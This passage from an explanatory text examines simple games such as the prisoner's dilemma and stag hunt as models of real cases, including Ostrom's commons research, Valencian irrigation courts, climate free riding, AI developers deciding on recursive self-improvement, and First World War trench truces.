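Ostrom objects mainly to the model's assumption that people can't change the rules. The prisoners can't change the prosecutor's rules because they are in jail, but herders may well be able to change theirs. She accepts that a modeller has to treat some constraints as fixed, but sees a danger when policymakers take them "on faith as being fixed in empirical settings". Dietz, Ostrom and colleagues (2002) likewise say in *The Drama of the Commons* that Hardin's logic depends on assumptions about people's motives, the rules they live under and the resource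 itself.

A government that makes this mistake can create the problem it meant to solve. Nepal nationalised its forests to protect them, but this disrupted the control villagers already had over local forests. Villagers who felt they had lost their forests began to overexploit them on a large scale. In 1978 the government started handing forest land back to the villages, with encouraging results.

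### An authority that makes mistakes

To see what state control would need to succeed, Ostrom adds an authority that fines herders 2 units of profit for grazing freely. If the authority never makes a mistake, a herder who grazes freely while the neighbour shows restraint gets 9 instead of 11, less than the 10 from restraint. If the neighbour grazes freely, restraint gives −1 and free grazing gives −2. Restraint is now strictly dominant, so both herders choose it and get 10.

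A real authority would sometimes fine the wrong person or miss a cheat. Let *y* be the probability that it fines a herder who cheats, and *x* the probability that it fines one who doesn't. If the neighbour is restrained, restraint is worth 10 − 2*x* on average and cheating is worth 11 − 2*y*. Restraint is better if

10 − 2*x* > 11 − 2*y*, which means *y* − *x* > 0.5.

The condition is the same if the neighbour cheats. An authority that judges both kinds of herder correctly with probability *p* has *y* = *p* and *x* = 1 − *p*, so *p* must be above 0.75. The table gives one herder's average payoff. (The last row is an addition to Ostrom's examples.)

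| Authority | Both restrain | Cheating on a restrained neighbour | Restraint while the neighbour cheats | Both cheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 11 | −1 | 0 |
| Always right | 10 | 9 | −1 | −2 |
| Right 70% of the time | 9.4 | 9.6 | −1.6 | −1.4 |
| Right 80% of the time | 9.6 | 9.4 | −1.4 | −1.6 |

With an authority that is right 70% of the time, the herders again face a prisoner's dilemma. Both cheat, and each gets −1.4, which is worse than the 0 they got before.

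The figure of three in four assumes that the authority is as likely to fine an innocent herder as to miss a cheat. If it never fines an innocent herder, it needs to catch only a little over half the cheats. The required accuracy also depends on the size of the fine. At 70% accuracy, any fine above 2.5 would restore restraint. With a fine of 3, for example, a herder whose neighbour shows restraint can expect 9.1 from doing the same and 8.9 from cheating. But wrongful fines then cost each honest herder 0.9 on average. If the authority does no better than guess, no fine is large enough.

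### A contract between the herders

Ostrom's alternative lets the herders negotiate before they put any animals on the meadow. They can sign a contract to graze half the limit each and split the cost of an enforcer, but it takes effect only if both sign. If enforcement costs 4 in total, each herder gets 10 − 2 = 8 under the contract. If either refuses to sign, they return to the original game and each gets 0, so a herder can't benefit from the other's restraint by refusing. The contract is worth signing as long as each herder's share of the cost is below 10.

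The comparison with state control isn't quite fair, because Ostrom's official makes mistakes and the herders' enforcer doesn't. If the herders hired a guard who charged the same fine of 2 and was right only 70% of the time, their dilemma would return too, and they would still have to pay the guard. Herders can refuse to sign a bad contract, but the contract's other advantage depends on real herders being better informed than officials. People who use the same meadow every year know roughly how many animals it can feed, can see what their neighbours are doing, and have a reason to report cheats. A distant agency has to pay for that information and make sure its inspectors do their jobs. Ostrom acknowledges that the herders could also misjudge the meadow, or that their monitoring could break down, so field evidence is needed to show how often groups avoid these failures.

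### Water in Valencia

On 29 May 1435, 84 farmers who shared two canals near Valencia met in a monastery to approve rules for their water. The rules covered who had a right to the water, how to divide it in good years and bad, who would maintain the canals, and the fines for breaking them. Ostrom (1990) uses irrigation in this part of Spain as one of her main examples of people governing a shared resource for centuries.

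Rain is scarce there, and stealing water in a dry season could save a farmer's whole crop. When the river is low, water passes from farm to farm in a fixed order. Each farmer can take as much as his crops need, as long as he wastes none, but if he isn't ready when the water arrives, he has to wait for the next round. So as their turn approaches, farmers tend to work near their gates, where they can easily watch the people ahead of them.

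The farmers on each canal elect an official called a syndic, who must farm land on the canal himself and usually has a few guards to patrol it. Every Thursday, the syndics of seven canals hold a court outside the cathedral. No lawyers take part, and the syndics decide each case immediately, without the one whose canal is involved.

Books of fines survive from Castellón, which had a similar system. They record 441 fines in 1443 and 499 in 1486, including roughly 200 a year for taking water illegally. Ostrom estimates that about 1,000 irrigators each had about 25 opportunities a year to steal, or 25,000 in total, which gives a recorded theft rate of 0.8%. Even if the guards missed three out of four thefts, the true rate would be only about 3%. The estimate is rough because it assumes each farmer had one opportunity per two-week rotation.

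The fines were usually no more than a few pennies, although the rules allowed much larger ones. In the herder game, a fine works only if its average cost exceeds the gain from cheating, and a few pennies can't have outweighed a saved crop. Ostrom argues that most farmers were willing to obey as long as others did. Small fines showed the offender that people were watching and reassured everyone else that they weren't being exploited. Watching also paid, because whoever reported an offence received a third of the fine and the syndic kept the rest.

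In the Japanese village of Yamanaka during the depression of the 1930s, almost everybody took wood illegally from the common land and knew that their neighbours did too. Witnesses said nothing, because they sympathised and expected the hardship to pass. This was far more forgiving than Grim, the strategy of defecting forever after a single defection. The offenders tried to limit what they took, and the commons survived.

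### Choosing to be fined

Records from Castellón can't show what the farmers would have done without fines. *Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) reports a laboratory experiment that varied whether people could talk and whether they could fine each other. In each group, eight students repeatedly divided tokens between a safe investment and a shared resource that became less profitable the more they all put in. Players had to pay a fee to fine someone. The table gives results for groups in which each player had 25 tokens a round.

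| What the group could do | Share of the possible profit earned | Share left after fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine | 21% | 21% |
| Fine, but not talk | 37% | 9% |
| Talk once, and choose not to have fines | 56% | 56% |
| Talk once, and choose to have fines | 93% | 90% |

When players could fine each other but not discuss a plan, overuse fell, but they spent so much on fining each other that they ended up worse off than with no fines. Groups that discussed a plan and chose their own fines hardly needed to use them. Their members broke the agreement in only 4% of decisions, compared with 42% in groups that had turned fines down.

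Only a few groups could choose whether to use fines, and those that chose them may have been more committed to cooperating from the start. The experimenters collected the fines, so nobody could refuse to pay, whereas a farmer might. The comparison therefore can't show how much difference the fines themselves made, but it suggests that people use penalties more sparingly when they have agreed on a plan first.

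### Eight features of lasting institutions

Ostrom compared long-lasting institutions with failed ones and proposed eight features that help an institution survive. The institution sets clear limits on who may use the resource. Its rules suit local conditions, and most users have a say in changing them. Monitors answer to the users, penalties start small and rise with repeated or serious offences, and people can settle disputes cheaply. Governments accept the users' right to organise. In large systems, such as the Valencian canals, smaller organisations sit inside bigger ones.

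In Ostrom's comparison, every robust institution had all the features that applied to it, and no failed institution had more than three. As Ostrom acknowledges, the robust cases don't test her list of features, because she derived it from them. The contrast with the failures is more informative, but a group whose members already get along may find it easier both to set up a court and to look after its fish.

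Other researchers have since tested the list on many more cases. *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor-Tomás, 2010) examined 91 studies and found good support for the features. It suggested splitting three of them in two, for example by separating limits on group membership from the boundaries of the resource. *Explaining Success and Failure in the Commons* (Baggio and colleagues, 2016) compared 69 fisheries, forests and irrigation systems, and found that clear limits on membership matter when the resource moves, as fish do, while monitoring matters more when it stays in place.

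### Who will do the work of making rules?

The list describes institutions that already exist, but somebody first has to create them. The political scientist Robert Bates argued that creating them is another collective-action problem, because people benefit from good rules whether or not they helped to make them. Suppose drawing up rules for 100 irrigators takes work worth 20, and the rules are worth 1 to each irrigator. The group would gain 80, but anyone who did all the work alone would lose 19. Jon Elster made a similar point about punishment, which burdens the punisher and benefits everybody. If the group rewards people for punishing, somebody has to provide the reward, which raises the same problem.

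Ostrom's two herders avoid this trap because their contract needs both signatures. With three herders, one might stay out of the contract and hope that the other two will restrain themselves without him. Ostrom cites a model by Okada and Kleimt in which any two or three players can make a contract. In that model, three players don't use enforcement even when it is free, but two may.

Her main reply to Bates uses the example of groundwater pumping around Los Angeles. Each company or farm had pumped as much as it profitably could, the water level had fallen, and seawater was seeping in. The pumpers formed associations, whose modest dues helped pay for studies of how much water was left. They then went to court to establish everyone's rights and agree on limits, and later set up a public district that could tax pumping and buy water to refill the ground. Each step brought some benefit before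 the next, more expensive one, whereas Bates's irrigators have to pay for all the rules at once.

The pumpers had help from the state of California, which provided the courts, paid a third of the cost of this kind of lawsuit and gave technical advice. Ostrom strongly doubts that they would have succeeded without such support. Pumpers in the Mojave Desert worked under the same state laws and failed to limit their use, so the support didn't guarantee success. Bates was right that making rules is a second collective-action problem, but people can solve it gradually while the first remains unsolved for years.

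### Larger groups and open seas

Success in managing a canal may not carry over to managing an ocean. The largest group in Ostrom's book has about 15,000 members, and each of her cases is within a single country. Size alone doesn't explain her results, though. More than 13,000 farmers in one of the Spanish systems managed to share water, while just over 200 fishers at Mawelle in Sri Lanka failed to protect their profits, even though they had similar interests and expected to go on fishing there. Nesting small organisations inside larger ones may help bigger groups, but a worldwide group has no equivalent of California's courts.

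Hardin's prediction has also come true where anyone could take as much as they liked. Ostrom cites the collapse of the Pacific sardine and Antarctic blue whale fisheries, and says the models "are not wrong" when real conditions come close to their assumptions.

In *The Tragedy of the Commons*, a later article for Econlib's encyclopedia, Hardin wrote that an "unmanaged commons" ends in ruin when resources are limited and desires are unlimited. Limiting the claim to unmanaged commons removes much of his disagreement with Ostrom. As evidence, Hardin describes 1974 satellite photographs of a fenced ranch in northern Africa. The owners moved their animals to a new section each year, and the ranch had plenty of grass, while herds had stripped the open land around it.

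The photographs compare private land with land open to everybody, so they can't show how a shared pasture with rules would have looked. The Swiss village of Törbel has had one for centuries. Under a rule written down in 1517, no citizen may send more cows to the summer pasture than he can feed through the winter. The official who enforced it could keep half of each fine, and the villagers have avoided overgrazing. Törbel shows that private ownership and overgrazing aren't the only possible outcomes, though it doesn't prove that private ownership would have done worse.

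### Did Ostrom reject simple games?

Ostrom attacks the prisoner's dilemma but does not reject such models. Her own argument relies on the herder game and four variations on it. Varying the authority's accuracy, for example, tests how robust the case for state control is.

She also chose different games for different problems. At Alanya in Turkey, about 100 fishers had been fighting over the best fishing spots. After a decade of experiments, they settled on a system in which they draw lots for spots each September. Every day they all move one spot east until January, then one spot west each day until May, so everyone gets a fair chance at the migrating fish. Anyone who sneaks into a good spot is likely to meet the person whose turn it is. Ostrom and Roy Gardner showed that the fishers' underlying problem wasn't a prisoner's dilemma at all but an "assignment" game, about who gets which place.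 (Their solution is incomplete, because nothing limits how many people can join.)

Ostrom and Franz Weissing also modelled irrigators who choose whether to steal water and whether to watch for thieves. The game has no single equilibrium, and the amount of theft depends on, among other things, the number of farmers and how burdensome watching is. Her later book, Ostrom (2005), includes a small "Snatch Game" and versions of other games with norms and monitoring added. She criticised how other writers used simple games but still used such games herself, evidently better than they did.

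Ostrom's approach gives up the clear predictions that made Hardin's pasture so persuasive. She lists conditions that make a group more likely to change its rules, such as a shared belief that keeping the current rules will hurt everyone, but she can't say how many of them are enough. She offers the list as a framework for building models because she thinks no single model could include everything on it.

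If people in the button dilemma agreed beforehand on which button to press, they couldn't enforce the agreement with fines, because the ballot is secret and an enforcer could only guess who had broken it. A lid over every blue button would keep even the toddlers safe without guards or fines, but Urban's rules don't let the voters add one.

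## What changes when the parties differ in interests and power?

A lid over every blue button would leave no voter worse off, so nobody would have much reason to oppose it. Most real rules do have opponents. For example, closing a country's coal mines helps protect people from heat and floods but puts miners out of work, so a miner might vote against closing them despite fully understanding the problem.

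Binary cases usually avoid this difficulty by giving every player the same payoffs. Ostrom's two herders each get 10 if both show restraint and nothing if both graze freely, so they agree on which outcome is better and only need a way to reach it. Suppose herder B also sells hay. If they ruin the meadow, A still gets nothing, but B gets 12 because A's animals need hay. B now prefers the ruined meadow, and a contract to show restraint would leave him 2 worse off. Leaving aside the cost of enforcement, A could still persuade B to sign by paying him between 2 and 10. But they would have to agree on the amount, and A might object to paying B for giving up a profit from the damage.

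### Winners and losers at home

Many researchers explain weak climate policy as free riding, which means benefiting from others' efforts without doing your share. On this view, each country is a player in a large prisoner's dilemma. It pays the full cost of its own emission cuts but gets only a small part of the benefit, so it leaves the cuts to others. In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2018; journal version 2020), Aklin and Mildenberger find the evidence for this explanation weak compared with its influence. They argue that climate policy mostly reflects conflict between winners and losers within each country.

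Suppose a carbon tax would cost a country's coal industry 4 and be worth 6 to everyone else in the country, through cleaner air and new jobs, whatever other countries do. A country that acted as one player would gain 2 and adopt the tax. But the losses fall on a few companies and towns, which have a strong reason to organise, while each of the millions of winners gains very little. If the coal industry has enough influence, the government rejects the tax. An outsider who saw only the rejection might blame free riding, but the government would have rejected the tax even if every other country had cut its emissions.

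Aklin and Mildenberger tested whether governments hold back because they fear that others will free-ride. If so, governments should do more when other countries do more and less when others do less, and they should do little until a treaty limits free riding. Aklin and Mildenberger found support for neither prediction in statistics, archives or interviews with political insiders. For example, the European Union ratified the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 treaty on emissions, in 2002, even though the United States under President George W. Bush had rejected it the year before.

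### What would free riders do?

Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Comment*, reply that standard models of collective action make neither of these predictions, so the evidence can't show whether free riding explains climate policy.

In a simple example, ten identical countries each decide how many units of emissions to cut. Every unit cut is worth 1 to each country, wherever the cut takes place. Cutting *a* units costs a country *a*²/2, so cutting slightly more costs about *a* per unit, which rises as the country cuts more. A selfish country stops at one unit, where that cost reaches the 1 it gets back. Each unit is worth 10 to the group, so under a binding agreement every country would cut ten units and get 50 after costs instead of 9.5.

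These countries are free riding, since they cut only a tenth as much as would be best for them all. But each of them makes some cuts without a treaty. If one country stops, the other nine keep cutting as much as before, because their own cuts are still worth the cost. And if extra cuts became less valuable as the total rose, a country would cut less when others cut more, instead of matching them.

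| | Governments match each other's efforts | Countries free-ride as in the example | Domestic conflict decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another country abandons its cuts | They cut less too | No change | No change, unless it shifts the balance at home |
| There is no treaty | They do very little | They do something, but too little | They act where the winners have more influence |

Aklin and Mildenberger's evidence counts against the first column but can't distinguish between the other two. It is still useful because a politician who refuses to act until China does is assuming something like the first column. Repeated-game models also allow matching, but only as one of many equilibria.

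In the same example, if five of the ten countries merged, each unit cut would be worth 5 to the new country, so it would cut five units in each of its old territories. Big countries should therefore do more for their size than small ones. Carbon prices from 2020 don't show this pattern, even after adjusting for many other differences between countries, which is some evidence that free riding isn't the main obstacle.

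Aklin and Mildenberger (2023) stood by their view in *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics*. They have a point about the burden of proof, because free riding can be compatible with what governments do without being the cause. It is also possible that free riding explains why nearly every country does too little, while domestic conflict explains why some do much more than others.

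### When other countries miss their targets

The preprint *Climate Change Policy Preferences and Foreign State Behavior* reports evidence that citizens, at least, do match other countries' efforts. Its survey experiments tested how 3,464 people in Switzerland react when important emitters miss their Paris Agreement targets. Support fell for tougher Swiss targets, and even for meeting the existing ones.

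The fall was particularly large among people who already disliked climate policy and felt that it placed a heavy economic burden on them or on society. So other countries' failures may matter partly because they strengthen one side of an argument at home. In the carbon tax example, news that a large emitter had missed its target could give the coal industry the votes it needed. Free riding abroad and conflict at home would then both have caused the decision. However, changes in survey answers don't always change policy, and Swiss voters have more direct influence than most because they often decide national questions by referendum.

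### Fitting games to past emissions

*The Strategic Dynamics of the Anthropocene* (Banihashemi, Storm and Barfuss, 2026) examines which game best fits the world's carbon dioxide emissions from 1850 to 2022. In its model, two blocs of countries play a game every year and gradually shift towards whichever option has the higher payoff. The table gives one bloc's payoffs.

| | Other bloc cooperates | Other bloc defects |
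|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 1 − *g* | −*f* |
| **Defect** | 1 | 0 |

Here *g* stands for greed, the gain from defecting on a cooperator, and *f* stands for fear, the loss from cooperating with a defector. If both are positive, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If only fear is positive, it is a stag hunt. If only greed is positive, it is chicken, in which each bloc wants the other to do the work but would rather do it alone than have nobody do it.

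Banihashemi and colleagues found that a prisoner's dilemma between two unequal blocs fitted the data far better than a stag hunt did. They couldn't rank chicken on equal terms because two different versions of it fitted, one of them much like the prisoner's dilemma. In the best-fitting model, one bloc produces 79% of emissions and defects mainly from greed, while the other defects mainly from fear. The researchers suggest that the blocs resemble the rich countries of the global North and the poorer countries of the South, although they gave the model only worldwide totals.

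The poor fit of the stag hunt is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model treats low emissions as cooperation. Suppose both blocs start by defecting 5% of the time, and *f* is 0.5. If *g* is 0.2, the average payoff is 0.95 for defecting and about 0.74 for cooperating, so defection spreads and emissions rise. If *g* is −0.2, as it could be in a stag hunt, the average payoff for cooperating is about 1.12, so defection fades and emissions fall. This makes rising emissions from a low start hard to reproduce with a stag hunt. But emissions were low in 1850 because few countries had many factories, and nobody was holding back to protect the climate. The poor fit is therefore little evidence about whether today's governments would cut emissions if they trusted each other.

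Banihashemi and colleagues see their result as complementary to Aklin and Mildenberger's argument. They say that even if domestic politics determines each country's policy, the overall outcome looks as if the blocs were playing a prisoner's dilemma. That may be true, but it doesn't show which policy would work. Banihashemi and colleagues recommend starting with the dominant emitters, by making clean energy cheaper and free riding more expensive, for example through carbon charges on imports. But if the main obstacle is a coal industry with too much influence, compensating coal towns might achieve more. A single series of worldwide emissions can't show which policy would work better, because it contains no information about any country's politics.

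### Dividing the gains by power

People can agree that cooperation is worthwhile and still fight over who gets the proceeds. Political parties often have to make laws with rivals they have just campaigned against. Rosokha, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of Political Inequality*, turned this situation into an experiment. Three players each choose between cooperating and a safe option, with these payoffs in the first round:

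| Other players who cooperate | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 40 | 50 | 110 |
| **Play safe** | 60 | 60 | 60 |

This is a stag hunt for three players in which the payoffs can change from round to round. After each round, players can spend points on a contest for power, and in the next round the cooperators divide the gains in proportion to their power. For half of the players, power depended only on how much each had just spent. For the other half, the rules multiplied a player's spending by the power that player already had, which gave incumbents an advantage. If two players have 60% and 40% of the power and spend equal amounts, the first rule gives them 50% each, while the second leaves the split at 60 to 40.

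The advantage can build up quickly. Suppose three cooperators have 40%, 30% and 30% of the power, and each spends in proportion to their share. Their shares would stay the same without the advantage, but with it the strongest player has 47% after one round, 61% after two and 83% after three, which leaves the others with about 8% each. Cooperating uses about 20 points, and full cooperation produces about 214 to divide, so a player needs nearly 10% of the power to break even. The two weaker players now do better by playing safe, which also hurts the strongest player, because cooperating alone yields only 40 points.

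Rosokha and colleagues ran the experiment with 288 people at Purdue University, in games that lasted eight rounds on average. Some played alone, and others made each decision in pairs. Those who played alone without an incumbency advantage cooperated about half the time. After adjusting for other factors, the advantage lowered cooperation by about 22 percentage points among people who played alone and by about 9 points among pairs, who cooperated less even without it.

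Even without the advantage, cooperation fell after the first round. By the tenth game, 87% of the people playing alone cooperated in the first round, but they cooperated only 48% of the time over all rounds. The contest itself seems to be part of the reason. An earlier experiment, *Evolution of cooperation in the indefinitely repeated collective action* (Rosokha, Lyu and colleagues, 2023), found much less cooperation when players could choose how much to spend on power than when the rules fixed that spending at a tenth of their earnings.

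These results fit a coalition government better than a climate agreement. A player who refuses to cooperate always gets 60, much as a party can leave a coalition and keep its seats, but a country that leaves a climate agreement is still affected by climate change. The players also couldn't negotiate with their rivals, whereas parties and governments do.

### A button for two AI developers

A recent dispute about artificial intelligence shows how much the choice of game can depend on a single assumption. In recursive self-improvement, an AI system designs a better one, which designs a better one still, and so on. At an AI safety event in October 2026, some people described the decision to start this process as a prisoner's dilemma between developers, and others disagreed. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) examines the question with a game in which two developers each decide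 whether to press a button that starts the process.

Pressing gives a developer a benefit of 1 and causes expected damage of *r* to both. If both press, the damage might add up to 2*r*. Alternatively, the second press might add nothing, for example because such a process either always ends in disaster or never does. The table shows what self-interested developers do in each case. (Conitzer works out four of the six games, and the other two follow from the same formulas.)

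| Damage from one press (*r*) | Damage adds up | Second press adds no damage |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | Both press and gain 1/2 each | Both press and gain 3/4 each |
| 3/4 | Prisoner's dilemma: both press and lose 1/2 each | Both press and gain 1/4 each |
| 3/2 | Neither presses | Stag hunt: both press and lose 1/2 each, or neither presses |

At 3/2, changing how the risks combine is enough to create a stag hunt where there was no dilemma. Turning the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt also requires a larger risk. In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer who is sure that its rival won't press should still press, to get 1/4 instead of nothing, so the two need an agreement with penalties. In the stag hunt, a developer with the same confidence has good reason to hold back, because pressing would turn 0 into −1/2.

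Conitzer thinks the stag hunt is closer to a common argument for going ahead, that the other side will do it anyway. He compares the situation to two tenants in a house that may be extremely flammable. If one lights candles and the house is flammable, it will burn down whatever the other does, so the other might as well enjoy candles too. He finds it odd that anyone would end up in this position, and suggests the tenants might have got used to lighting much smaller, safer candles.

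The argument depends on the second press adding little damage. When *r* is 3/2, pressing after a rival makes sense only if the second press does less than two thirds as much damage as the first. Conitzer thinks the truth probably lies between the two columns.

This game again assumes that everyone has the same interests, because both developers have the same *r*. Suppose instead that *r* is 3/4 for one developer and 3/2 for the other, and that a second press adds no damage. The first developer will press whatever the second does. The second will then press too, because losing 1/2 is better than losing 3/2. The first still gains 1/4, so it prefers this outcome to one in which nobody presses, and promises from its rival won't change its mind. If it has underestimated the danger, better evidence might change its mind. But if it does have more to gain or less to lose, the two developers have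 a conflict of interest that trust alone can't resolve.

The model also leaves out antitrust law, which limits what rival companies may agree to. Conitzer adds that there may be no single moment when a developer presses a button, although people could create one by defining a clear red line.

### Choosing the game

If the damage from each press adds up, Conitzer's game is a prisoner's dilemma only when the expected damage one press does to each developer is between half the presser's benefit and the full benefit. Someone who calls the situation a prisoner's dilemma is therefore making a claim about how dangerous the technology is, perhaps without noticing. By Conitzer's account, most people at the event would have put the damage well above that range.

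Climate researchers disagree about the game as well. Martin, Timmons and Lunn reviewed 165 sources in *How Well do Economic Games Model Collective Climate Action?*, covering several kinds of game, including public goods games, shared-resource problems and threshold games like Barrett and Dannenberg's. In *Coordination games vs prisoner's dilemma in sustainability games*, Carrozzo Magli and Manfredi criticise recent work that treats most climate diplomacy as a coordination problem, a family of games that includes the stag hunt. Banihashemi and colleagues cite that paper in warning that short-term interests can bring back the incentives of a prisoner's dilemma.

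The choice of game affects who bears the burden of solving the problem. If climate policy is a prisoner's dilemma between countries, those that cut emissions too little should face penalties. If it is a stag hunt, they mainly need reassurance that others will cut too, which demands much less of them. A government that wants to avoid penalties therefore has a reason to favour the stag hunt, while one that already taxes carbon heavily has a reason to favour the prisoner's dilemma. When the evidence fits more than one game, the political disagreement is often about which one to use.

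A defender of simple games can reply that this is a good reason to write the payoffs down. Two people who disagree about whether AI developers are in a race could fill in Conitzer's table and soon find out whether they disagree about the size of the damage or about how much a second press adds to it. They could then look for evidence on that point, and others could see which numbers their advice depended on.

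This is a strong reply, but it works only for assumptions that appear in the table. A game between two countries has no payoffs for the coal industry, and estimating each country's payoffs more carefully wouldn't reveal this omission. Someone has to suggest different players, as Aklin and Mildenberger did.

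## How have binary models fared when tested against real cases?

Binary-choice models have had mixed success with real cases. A model of bank runs explains well why insured depositors don't panic. A clear prediction from a model of female genital cutting failed in Sudan. The most famous historical use of the prisoner's dilemma, to explain truces in the First World War, fits only part of the evidence, and critics doubt that the soldiers faced a prisoner's dilemma.

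### Truces in the trenches

Soldiers on the Western Front often avoided killing each other. One British staff officer was astonished to see Germans walking about within rifle range while the British took no notice. In some sectors both sides held their fire at mealtimes, and in others snipers did not fire at certain places. The sociologist Tony Ashworth documented these truces in a 1980 book based on diaries, letters and recollections from nearly all of the 57 British divisions.

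In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, Axelrod (1984) used Ashworth's history to test a theory. He had held two tournaments in which computer programs played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move, won both. Axelrod thought soldiers had arrived at something similar.

In Axelrod's account, the players are two battalions in opposing trenches, and each can shoot to kill or deliberately miss. Shooting to kill is better in the short run whatever the other side does, because a weakened enemy will be less dangerous if headquarters orders a major battle. But both battalions prefer mutual restraint to mutual killing, so a single encounter would be a prisoner's dilemma. Trench warfare kept the same units opposite each other for long periods, which gave each side a reason to hold back so that the other would continue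 to do the same.

Many details fit this account. The opening months of the war were mobile and very bloody, and truces appeared once the lines stopped moving. Soldiers also showed they could retaliate. German snipers would fire at one spot on a cottage wall until they cut a hole in it. One British soldier wrote that it would be easy to shell the road used to bring up the Germans' rations, but that the Germans would then cut off his own.

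Axelrod's most striking evidence is how the truces ended. Headquarters had trouble checking whether soldiers were really fighting. One unit kept a coil of German wire and sent in a piece whenever it had to prove it had patrolled no man's land. Then commanders began ordering raids on enemy trenches, which soldiers couldn't fake because a raid had to produce prisoners or casualties. Each raid provoked revenge, and the truces collapsed.

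### What the prisoner's dilemma leaves out

Northcott and Alexandrova (2015), in *Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't explain much*, went back to Ashworth's book and found much that the theory doesn't explain. Ashworth estimated that truces existed only about a quarter of the time. Units elsewhere on the front also faced each other for long periods, so repetition can't explain the difference. A repeated prisoner's dilemma has both cooperative and hostile equilibria, so the theory is compatible with a truce in one sector and fighting in the next. Ashworth's own explanation is that elite units had different attitudes and incentives from ordinary ones, and nearly all truces were between ordinary units.

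Tit for tat also poorly describes how soldiers retaliated. If both sides had followed it without mistakes, nobody would ever have broken a truce, but soldiers often did. Seiyama (2018), in *How Was the Cooperative Relationship in Trench Warfare Brought about?*, points out that under tit for tat a single stray shot should have set off an endless exchange of revenge. Soldiers often hit back two or three times as hard, and the fighting still died down.

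Axelrod suggests that retaliation died down partly because many shots missed. Suppose soldiers answer every harmful shot with three shots, and one in four of those does harm. Each harmful shot then leads to 0.75 more on average, and the exchange ends after about four harmful shots in total. If half the shots did harm, each would lead to 1.5 more and the fighting would escalate. The explanation is plausible, but it depends on the accuracy of the weapons, which isn't part of the prisoner's dilemma.

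Treating each battalion as a single player hides other things that mattered. Gunners were hard for the enemy to reach, so they had less to lose than the infantry from breaking a truce. When enemy guns opened fire, infantrymen would persuade their own gunners to shell the enemy's infantry, who would then press the enemy gunners to stop. Ashworth also found that tunnelling under enemy trenches disrupted truces, independently of the raids.

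Axelrod noticed that truces changed how soldiers felt about each other. After a salvo sent both sides diving for cover, a German soldier climbed up and shouted an apology, blaming "that damned Prussian artillery". Axelrod suggests that cooperation had changed the payoffs, because the two sides had begun to care about each other. Northcott and Alexandrova reply that this moral feeling helped truces last and that the original game doesn't explain it.

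They also doubt that the model helped anyone notice something new, because the soldiers already understood the logic of retaliation. One soldier wrote a story in which the British have orders to raid the Germans and bring back a prisoner or a body. A British soldier crosses over with a stray German dog and offers it, along with some money, to any German willing to be captured. The Germans refuse but offer a fresh corpse if the British call off the raid.

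### Were the soldiers in a dilemma at all?

Northcott and Alexandrova think Axelrod argued for his payoffs too briefly. Gelman goes further in *Methodology as ideology* (2008), saying the soldiers were not generally in a prisoner's dilemma, because holding fire immediately reduced their risks. On the political science site Good Authority, he adds that commanders had to manipulate the situation to get soldiers to shoot, and credits Joanne Gowa with making the same point in 1986.

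To illustrate the disagreement with numbers, suppose enemy fire does 3 units of harm to a battalion. Axelrod thinks the advantage of weakening the enemy (say, 2) is greater than the immediate risk a battalion takes by firing (1). Gelman thinks the risk is greater, so the table swaps the two numbers for his view.

| What happens | Your payoff on Axelrod's view | Your payoff on Gelman's view |
|---|---|---|
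| Both sides hold back | 0 | 0 |
| You fire and they hold back | 1 | −1 |
| You hold back and they fire | −3 | −3 |
| Both sides fire | −2 | −4 |

The middle column is a prisoner's dilemma. In the last column, holding back is strictly dominant, so soldiers would keep the peace even if they met only once. Commanders could still make them fight by imposing a penalty of more than 1 for holding back, as long as they could tell who was doing so. Raids let commanders tell who was holding back, so Axelrod's best evidence fits both columns.

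Other evidence may help distinguish between Axelrod's payoffs and Gelman's. The soldier who thought about shelling the ration road held back because he feared retaliation, which suggests that he was tempted. Axelrod's payoffs may therefore suit artillery, which could do a lot of damage at little risk, while Gelman's may suit an infantryman whose shot would draw fire on his own trench. It would also help to know what battalions did just before leaving a sector for good. A selfish battalion should have started killing on its last day under Axelrod's payoffs, but not under Gelman's.

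A reviewer of Axelrod's book in The New York Review of Books assumed yet another set of payoffs, in which the soldiers preferred victory to stalemate and stalemate to death or defeat, and also called the result a prisoner's dilemma. In Axelrod's version, soldiers weaken the enemy because they want to survive the next battle, whereas in the reviewer's they want to win. If the same history fits such different motives, the fit is weak evidence for any of them.

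### Templates and replies

Northcott and Alexandrova leave open the possibility that models are useful. They describe a view, which Alexandrova had defended earlier, that a model is only a template for a causal claim, and researchers have to complete it with outside knowledge. For the trenches, the template might be that two sides can sustain restraint if they meet repeatedly and each can punish the other. To explain a particular truce, a historian would have to establish, as Ashworth had done without the template, who controlled the shooting, what those people wanted, and whether they expected to stay.

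One defence of the prisoner's dilemma is that researchers have tested it in thousands of laboratory experiments. Critics answer that these experiments mostly show how much other factors, such as friendship or the wording of the instructions, affect cooperation, and that laboratory results may not hold elsewhere.

Another defence is that payoffs only summarise what people choose, so the model doesn't need to describe what soldiers thought or felt. Northcott and Alexandrova reply that the model would still have to predict the soldiers' behaviour correctly, and that an account of the trenches without fear or trust would leave out most of what Ashworth discovered. The model might also be useful for advising battalions on what they ought to do, but only if it describes their situation accurately.

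They give more weight to the idea that the prisoner's dilemma guides research, and accept that it has sometimes done so, for example by inspiring a better account of how entrepreneurs deal with investors. But they count almost 16,000 articles about the dilemma since 1960 in a single database and find very few that explain a particular real event in detail. They chose Axelrod's study because it was the most famous detailed application and arguably the best.

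*Model Pluralism* (Veit 2019) offers a partial reply to Northcott and Alexandrova. Veit lists them among philosophers who may have been too critical because they compare one model at a time with the world, and argues that scientists usually need several models, even for a single aspect of a phenomenon. In an earlier abstract, *Who Is Afraid of Model Pluralism?* (2018), Veit says that simple evolutionary games let researchers explore several ways something could have happened.

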